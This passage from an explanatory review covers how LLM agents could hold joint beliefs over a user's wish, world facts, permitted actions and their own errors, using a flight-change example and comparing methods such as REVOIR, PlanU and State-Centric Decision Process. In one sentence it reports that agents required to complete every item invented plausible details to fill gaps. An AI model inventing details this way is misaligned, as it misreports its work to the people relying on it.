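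An agent with two separate scores can't use this overlap. If it opens the booking and finds a flexible ticket, it knows the fare type but still considers both wishes equally likely. An agent with a joint belief keeps only the "flexible" column, so the same lookup raises the probability that the customer wants a change from 0.5 to 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9, without another message from the customer.

Whether 0.9 is enough to act without asking depends on the stakes. With the earlier payoffs (10 for the right action, −20 for the wrong one, and a penalty of 1 for a question), changing the flexible ticket immediately has an average payoff of 7 and asking first has 9, so the agent should still ask. If it can correct a mistake for a penalty of 2, the average payoff of acting immediately rises to 9.8, and it should act without asking.

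The same lookup shows whether a change is allowed. If the ticket is basic, changing it is not a valid action. Here the fare alone determines whether a change is allowed, so the action set adds no uncertainty of its own. It would add some if the customer had upgraded from basic economy, because the airline's rules don't cover that case. The belief would then have to include what the airline would allow as another unknown.

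The 0.9 also depends on the table being right. Suppose the agent gives a 50% chance to the table and 50% to a model in which wish and fare are unrelated. Both models expect half of all tickets to be flexible, so finding a flexible one doesn't favour either model. The probability that the customer wants a change is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the agent can't undo a mistake, the value of acting at once falls from 7 to 1.

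In general, with m for the candidate models, the full belief is

P(wish, facts, valid actions | run) = Σₘ P(wish, facts, valid actions | run, m) × P(m | run).

Existing proposals each supply only part of this.

### A hidden wish in a visible world

REVOIR is based on what Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call a conversational assistance game. A user and an agent take turns and share one reward,

R = G(s, θ) − C(user's action, agent's action).

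The user's wish, θ, is hidden from the agent. G measures how well the final state s fulfils the wish, and C covers the trouble of reading questions, writing answers or receiving the wrong help. The state consists of the outside world (a room, say, or a code base) and the conversation so far. Once a modeller has fixed how users behave, the game becomes a POMDP, and each message updates the agent's belief about the wish:

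new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × P(message | state, θ).

In this model, only the wish is hidden. The agent's policy takes the whole state as its input, so the agent already sees the fare, and looking it up would tell it nothing new. The game also draws the wish and the starting state of the world from separate distributions, so the wish and the fare cannot be linked at the start.

The game could also hide the fare, and the link could then come from the user's message. Suppose all four combinations start with probability 0.25, and 90% of customers whose ticket suits their plans write something short like "please sort it out" because they expect no trouble. Only 10% of the others are so brief, since they usually explain themselves. After a short message, the matching combinations get 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 each and the others get 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 each. Dividing by the total of 0.5 gives 0.45 and 0.05, the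 same values as in the table.

REVOIR tracks only a belief about what the user wants, and one of its results is a reason for caution about modeling everything jointly. In the household tests, it did substantially better when it updated each preference separately than when it kept one joint belief about all of them, although the joint belief also did well when the prompt contained examples of other users. A preference for non-dairy milk, for instance, may have little to do with wanting drinks served first. A joint belief helps only if the links between its parts are real and the language model estimates them reasonably well.

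*Agent-World* (2026) uses a POMDP that hides both the user's intent and the state of the environment, which the agent has to infer from what its tools return. Each environment comes with a database and a fixed set of tools. The model therefore covers both the request and the world, but it doesn't by itself give an agent a belief about either. Wang and colleagues point out that many agents still have no explicit belief of this kind.

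### Adding up the uncertainty of a run

The broadest formula comes from Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reducible Uncertainty Modeling for Reliable Large Language Model Agents*, the first version of their paper on agent uncertainty. For a run with T steps, it is

U(run) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σᵢ [U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)].

U can be entropy or another measure that obeys the chain rule. E₀ is the task, O₀ is the opening request, Aᵢ is the agent's action at step i, and Oᵢ is the observation that follows. Eᵢ is the environment state, which includes the transcript and the company's database.

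The formula assumes that the set of tools is known, so a command that the agent hasn't discovered adds nothing to the total. It also assumes that the state changes by a fixed rule, which excludes cases such as another customer buying the last seat while the agent is thinking. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may not suit unreliable or hostile observations. Agents facing these may need to represent explicitly how far they trust each source, for example with ranges of probabilities instead of single values.

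Another difficulty is that E includes records the agent can't see. Given the true record, the result of an accurate lookup is certain, so the lookup's observation term is zero. The agent's ignorance of the fare can appear only in the opening term, which the lookup doesn't reduce. With entropy as the measure, no term is negative, so the total can't fall as the run gets longer. That is correct for measuring how unpredictable a whole transcript is, but not for measuring whether the agent now knows enough to act.

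Oh and colleagues therefore propose a second total that can fall. If an action seeks information and is grounded in the evidence so far, the step contributes

−Info(Oᵢ; O₀ | rest of the conversation),

where Info is the mutual information between the new observation and the opening request. Every other step adds its action and observation terms as before. Reading a record or asking the customer counts as seeking information. Thinking, changing the database and giving a final answer don't.

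In the flight example, the agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the wish. Looking up the fare removes 0.53 bits. If the agent then asks and gets a clear answer, the remaining 0.47 bits disappear. An action it is sure of adds no uncertainty, so the total is zero. An agent that guesses at once, picking each action half the time, keeps the 1 bit about the wish and adds 1 bit about the action, for a total of 2 bits.

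This example measures information about the customer's wish, whereas the published formula measures information about the words of the request. If every customer wrote "please sort it out", the request would have zero entropy and could share no information with any reply, so the formula would subtract nothing even for a perfect answer.

Sorting actions by type also causes errors. An attempt to book a full flight may fail and reveal that there are no seats, but the attempt counts as a change to the database, so it adds uncertainty. Oh and colleagues show that their new total is a lower bound on the original one. This follows from replacing positive terms with negative ones, and it doesn't show that the new total predicts failure any better. They suggest prompts for classifying actions and ways to estimate the mutual information, but they haven't tested the complete method. They moved the proposal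 to an appendix in the revised paper.

They do say that a good measure should be lower on average for successful runs than for failed ones. A single total could meet that standard without showing whether the agent's uncertainty was about the customer, the fare or the rules.

### PlanU: random outcomes and varying answers

*PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) combines two other sources of uncertainty: actions can have random results, and a language model can give different outputs for the same prompt. It uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences, tries the promising ones and uses the results to revise its estimates for earlier steps.

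RAP, an earlier tree search, samples several predictions of what will happen from the language model and keeps only the most frequent one, which can lead to the wrong choice. In a simple investment problem, stock A always earns 0.9, while stock B has a 60% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns nothing. RAP treats B as certain to earn 1 and chooses it over A, although B earns only 0.6 on average.

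PlanU stores a whole distribution of returns for each action as a list of quantiles. With five quantiles, A would be (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) and B would be (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), which averages 0.6. The starting values come from the probability that the language model gives to the action, and each trial then moves them towards the returns the agent actually gets. To choose what to try next, PlanU uses the score

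average return + c × novelty of the state ÷ number of times tried.

The constant c sets the weight of exploration in the search. If c is 1 and the novelty is 0.6, an action with an average of 0.5 after six tries scores 0.6, while one with an average of 0.4 after two tries scores 0.7, so PlanU tries the second action. A text encoder handles some of the model's variability by giving similar values to different descriptions of the same state, such as "the table is to the left of the person" and "the person is to the right of the table".

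Deng and colleagues tested this on Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks, in which they made each action fail 20% of the time. A failed action left the blocks where they were. RAP-E is a version of RAP that takes account of gaps in its own knowledge. The figures are success rates in percent, by the minimum number of steps a puzzle requires:

| Method | Mistral-7B, 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps | DeepSeek distilled 8B, 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
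|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 51.4 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 72.4 | 20.0 | 19.6 |
| RAP-E | 59.2 | 33.8 | 8.4 | 69.7 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| PlanU | 80.3 | 55.9 | 21.7 | 81.6 | 45.5 | 19.6 |

PlanU clearly leads with Mistral-7B, but with the DeepSeek model its lead nearly disappears on the longer puzzles. In a simulated shop, it completed 50% of tasks, against 30% for the best alternative, but there were only ten tasks. The models are also small and old.

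Deng and colleagues tested how PlanU handles model uncertainty by shuffling the sentences in the prompt or adding irrelevant ones. PlanU learned only slightly more slowly. This shows that it can cope with a model whose answers vary. If the model makes the same mistake every time, PlanU can correct it only if the environment's reward exposes the mistake.

PlanU is hard to use for a real booking because its search needs repeated trials with rewards, which a live booking doesn't allow. The goal is also given in advance. Even in a good simulator, PlanU puts all uncertainty into one distribution of returns. If half of all ill passengers have insurance, cancelling looks like an action that works half the time. The search can learn that checking the insurance is worthwhile only if checking is an available action and its result becomes part of the next state.

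### What the user wants and what the robot can do

In robotics, Yuan and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating ambiguous instructions and uncertain movements as separate problems. KnowNo deals only with the instructions, while other methods measure only how much the robot's proposed movements vary.

Their own method calibrates a single set of options that reflects both what the user may want and what the robot is likely to do successfully.

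The calibration covers every correct option. It scores each example by the correct option to which the model gave the lowest probability, so that the robot asks about all plausible choices instead of guessing an unstated preference. As a result, the robot also asks when the user would be happy with any of them.

When requests to put a cup in a bin were ambiguous, the robot succeeded in 13 of 20 trials if it could ask questions, and in 16 of 20 after it had also learned from human demonstrations. Learning changed what the robot could do, so Yuan and colleagues had to recalibrate the system afterwards. A customer-service agent would also need recalibration whenever its company added a tool, because the old calibration examples would no longer represent its choices.

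The method still leaves out uncertainty about the simulator that predicts the results, which Yuan and colleagues assume is always right.

| Proposal | What the user wants | State of the world | Action set | The model's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-rule formula (Oh and colleagues) | Part of the opening term | Includes hidden records, changes by a fixed rule | Given | Only the spread of the next action |
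| Assistance game (Nguyen-Hien and colleagues) | Hidden, with a belief | Included but visible | Given | Not covered |
| PlanU (Deng and colleagues) | Given | Random outcomes | Given | Varying outputs |
| Robot method (Yuan and colleagues) | Several possible intentions | Simulator assumed correct | Sampled, with "none of the above" | Corrected on average by calibration |

### Possibilities nobody listed

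A joint belief assigns probabilities only to items on some list. In PROUR, for example, Li and colleagues prompt the model to choose from a given list of tools. A tool missing from that list can't appear among the options, however many samples the method takes.

An agent can reserve some probability for "something else". Suppose it gives 10% to wishes that aren't on its list and 90% to changing or cancelling. The customer then mentions a brother, which has a probability of 0.02 if the customer wants to change or cancel and 0.2 if they want something else. The probability of "something else" rises to

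0.1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.53,

so the agent should ask what the customer has in mind. The weak point is the 0.2. Nobody can say how likely a message is under a wish that nobody has described, so this number is a guess.

In *State-Centric Decision Process*, Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) make the deeper objection that nobody can fix the set of states in advance on websites and command lines, because the differences that matter depend on the goal. Two browsing histories may be equivalent for an agent summarising a page but not for one making a purchase. A description detailed enough for every goal would repeat the whole history, and a shorter one would suit only some goals. The researchers apply the objection to POMDPs too, since Bayes' rule requires a set of states and transition probabilities.

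The objection is especially hard to answer for a joint belief, because the goal is one of the unknowns, and until the agent knows the goal, it doesn't know which facts it needs beliefs about. If the customer wants another flight, the agent needs to know about free seats and fare rules. If they want a refund, it needs to know about insurance and illness, and if the brother is to travel, it needs his name.

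Jeong and colleagues go too far in concluding that transition probabilities are undefined in such environments. The complete history always works as a state because it leaves nothing out, and the database behind τ-bench is a definite hidden state. But their objection is still serious in practice, because no two long runs have the same history, so nobody can estimate the probabilities by counting what usually happens next. One answer is to keep a separate list of facts for each wish and calculate P(wish) × P(facts relevant to that wish | wish), but this again works only for wishes that have been listed.

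### Building the state during the run

The State-Centric Decision Process has the agent build its own states as it works. The agent first writes a chain of conditions that leads from the present situation to the goal. For the flight, these might be "the booking is open", "the fare is known" and "the customer has a seat on Saturday". It then repeats a short loop:

1. Choose an action that should make the next condition true.
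2. Check the result and count how many of the next conditions now hold. Opening the booking may satisfy two at once.
3. If none holds, try another action. After a set number of failures, write a new chain from the current point.

The conditions that pass the check become the states of the run. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips within a budget and other limits, the method passed 61.7% of tasks with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 15.0% for the best alternative with the same model. But its agent chose only among options that already met the limits, so some of the gain came from this filter. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the method scored 59.2 with GPT-4, compared with 47.9 for the next-best method that needed no training.

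This answers the objection about fixed states, but it doesn't produce a joint belief. The goal comes with the task, so the method can't represent uncertainty about what a customer wants. It also either accepts a condition or doesn't, without assigning a probability. Jeong and colleagues report that the check on the final condition agreed with the correct answer in 79% of cases on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and in 60% on the harder MuSiQue. In web research, they got better results when the agent passed on partial findings marked as uncertain. When it had to complete every item, it tended to invent plausible details to fill the gaps.

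They also prove that the next state depends only on the current state and the remaining plan, which is what "Markov" requires. The proof assumes that the environment's response depends on nothing else in the history, which can easily be false. For example, the current condition may include only "the booking is open", but whether a change is allowed also depends on the fare.

### Writing a small model for each case

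Another approach keeps probabilities but drops the single permanent list. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), a language model writes a small probabilistic program for each situation. It chooses the relevant variables, describes how they depend on one another, and turns this description into code. An ordinary program then calculates the probabilities by rejection sampling, drawing many random cases and discarding those that contradict the evidence.

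For the flight, the program might represent only what the customer wants and the type of ticket. Out of 1,000 randomly generated customers, about 500 would have a flexible ticket, and about 450 of those would want a change. If the database shows a flexible ticket, the program discards the customers without one and returns 0.9 as the probability that this customer wants a change. If the customer then mentions a brother, none of the 1,000 cases would match, a clear sign that the language model should write a new program with more possible wishes. There would be no such sign if the customer never mentioned him.

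The arithmetic is sound, so any serious error must come from the program. The method keeps the first program that runs and returns a result, so it would accept one that leaves out insurance or reverses the link between wish and fare.

An agent could also learn a model from experience. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) presents Pinductor, which builds a POMDP with the help of a language model and evaluates it by the beliefs it produces, without seeing the true hidden state. A planner then uses these beliefs to choose actions. The paper compares Pinductor with POMDP Coder, which does see the hidden states while learning. Pinductor worked best with a setting that encouraged exploration, while POMDP Coder needed none. The paper's explanation is that an agent without access to the state has to explore to resolve its uncertainty. Such exploration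 does little harm in a test environment but is much less acceptable with a customer's booking.

### One language model behind every number

Even if the structure is right, all the numbers in REVOIR come from one language model. In the set-up Matsnev describes, a single output contains the agent's reasoning, its action and all its uncertainty scores. If the model doesn't account for the brother, he will be missing from all these estimates.

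Suppose three checks each miss a certain kind of error 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they always fail together, all three miss it 20% of the time, and the two extra checks provide only false reassurance. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that errors are also correlated across steps, because the agent bases each step on its own earlier outputs. Faulty tools and changing environments add uncertainty that examining the language model can't reveal.

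The formula at the start of this section allows for errors through P(m | run), the probability that each candidate model is right. But if the same language model supplies that probability, its estimate of its own reliability can be wrong for the same reasons as its other estimates. Averaging over the candidates also requires at least one of them to be roughly right if it is to help.

The better replies use evidence from outside the model. A program can count the 24 hours since a booking, and a database can confirm the fare. A different language model may make different errors, though models trained on similar text probably share many. Conformal calibration uses past results, so it doesn't depend on the model detecting its own errors, but its guarantee holds only on average, over cases like those already seen. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave REVOIR a different user model from the one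 in the benchmark's simulator, it remained fairly robust to the mismatch. This result is encouraging for one part of the joint belief, but it doesn't show what happens when the wishes, the replies and the scores are all wrong in the same way.

### Missing labels and extra computation

Most tests record only whether a run succeeded, and Matsnev's also record whether each request was incomplete. These labels aren't enough to tell what an agent should have been unsure about. For example, an agent that misunderstands 20% of customers but never breaks a rule could have the same 80% success rate as one that understands everyone but makes a forbidden change in 20% of runs. The first agent should ask more questions, while the second should check the policy.

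Simulators could supply much of the missing information. In τ-bench, the customer's hidden instructions contain the wish and the database contains the facts, so researchers could check what probability an agent gave to the true combination. A standard penalty is −log₂ of that probability. If the made-up table describes real customers correctly, the joint belief averages 1.47 bits, while an agent that treats wish and fare as unrelated averages 2 bits. If the two really are unrelated, the joint belief does worse, averaging about 2.74 bits.

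People who write test scenarios decide how often each combination occurs, so an agent could learn the writers' habits instead of those of real customers. Permission is hard to label when the rulebook has a gap, since there may be no right answer until someone at the airline decides.

Joint beliefs also take a lot of computation. PROUR already samples 20 actions for each decision. With five possible states of the world for each goal, it would need 100 samples, and repeating this with three language models would take 300.

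An agent can avoid most of this by modeling together only the unknowns whose connection could change what it does. Linking the fare to what the customer wants is useful because looking up the fare may remove the need to ask the customer, and the fare also determines whether a change is allowed. The agent can keep a separate belief about whether the customer prefers an aisle or a window seat until it knows there will be a flight.
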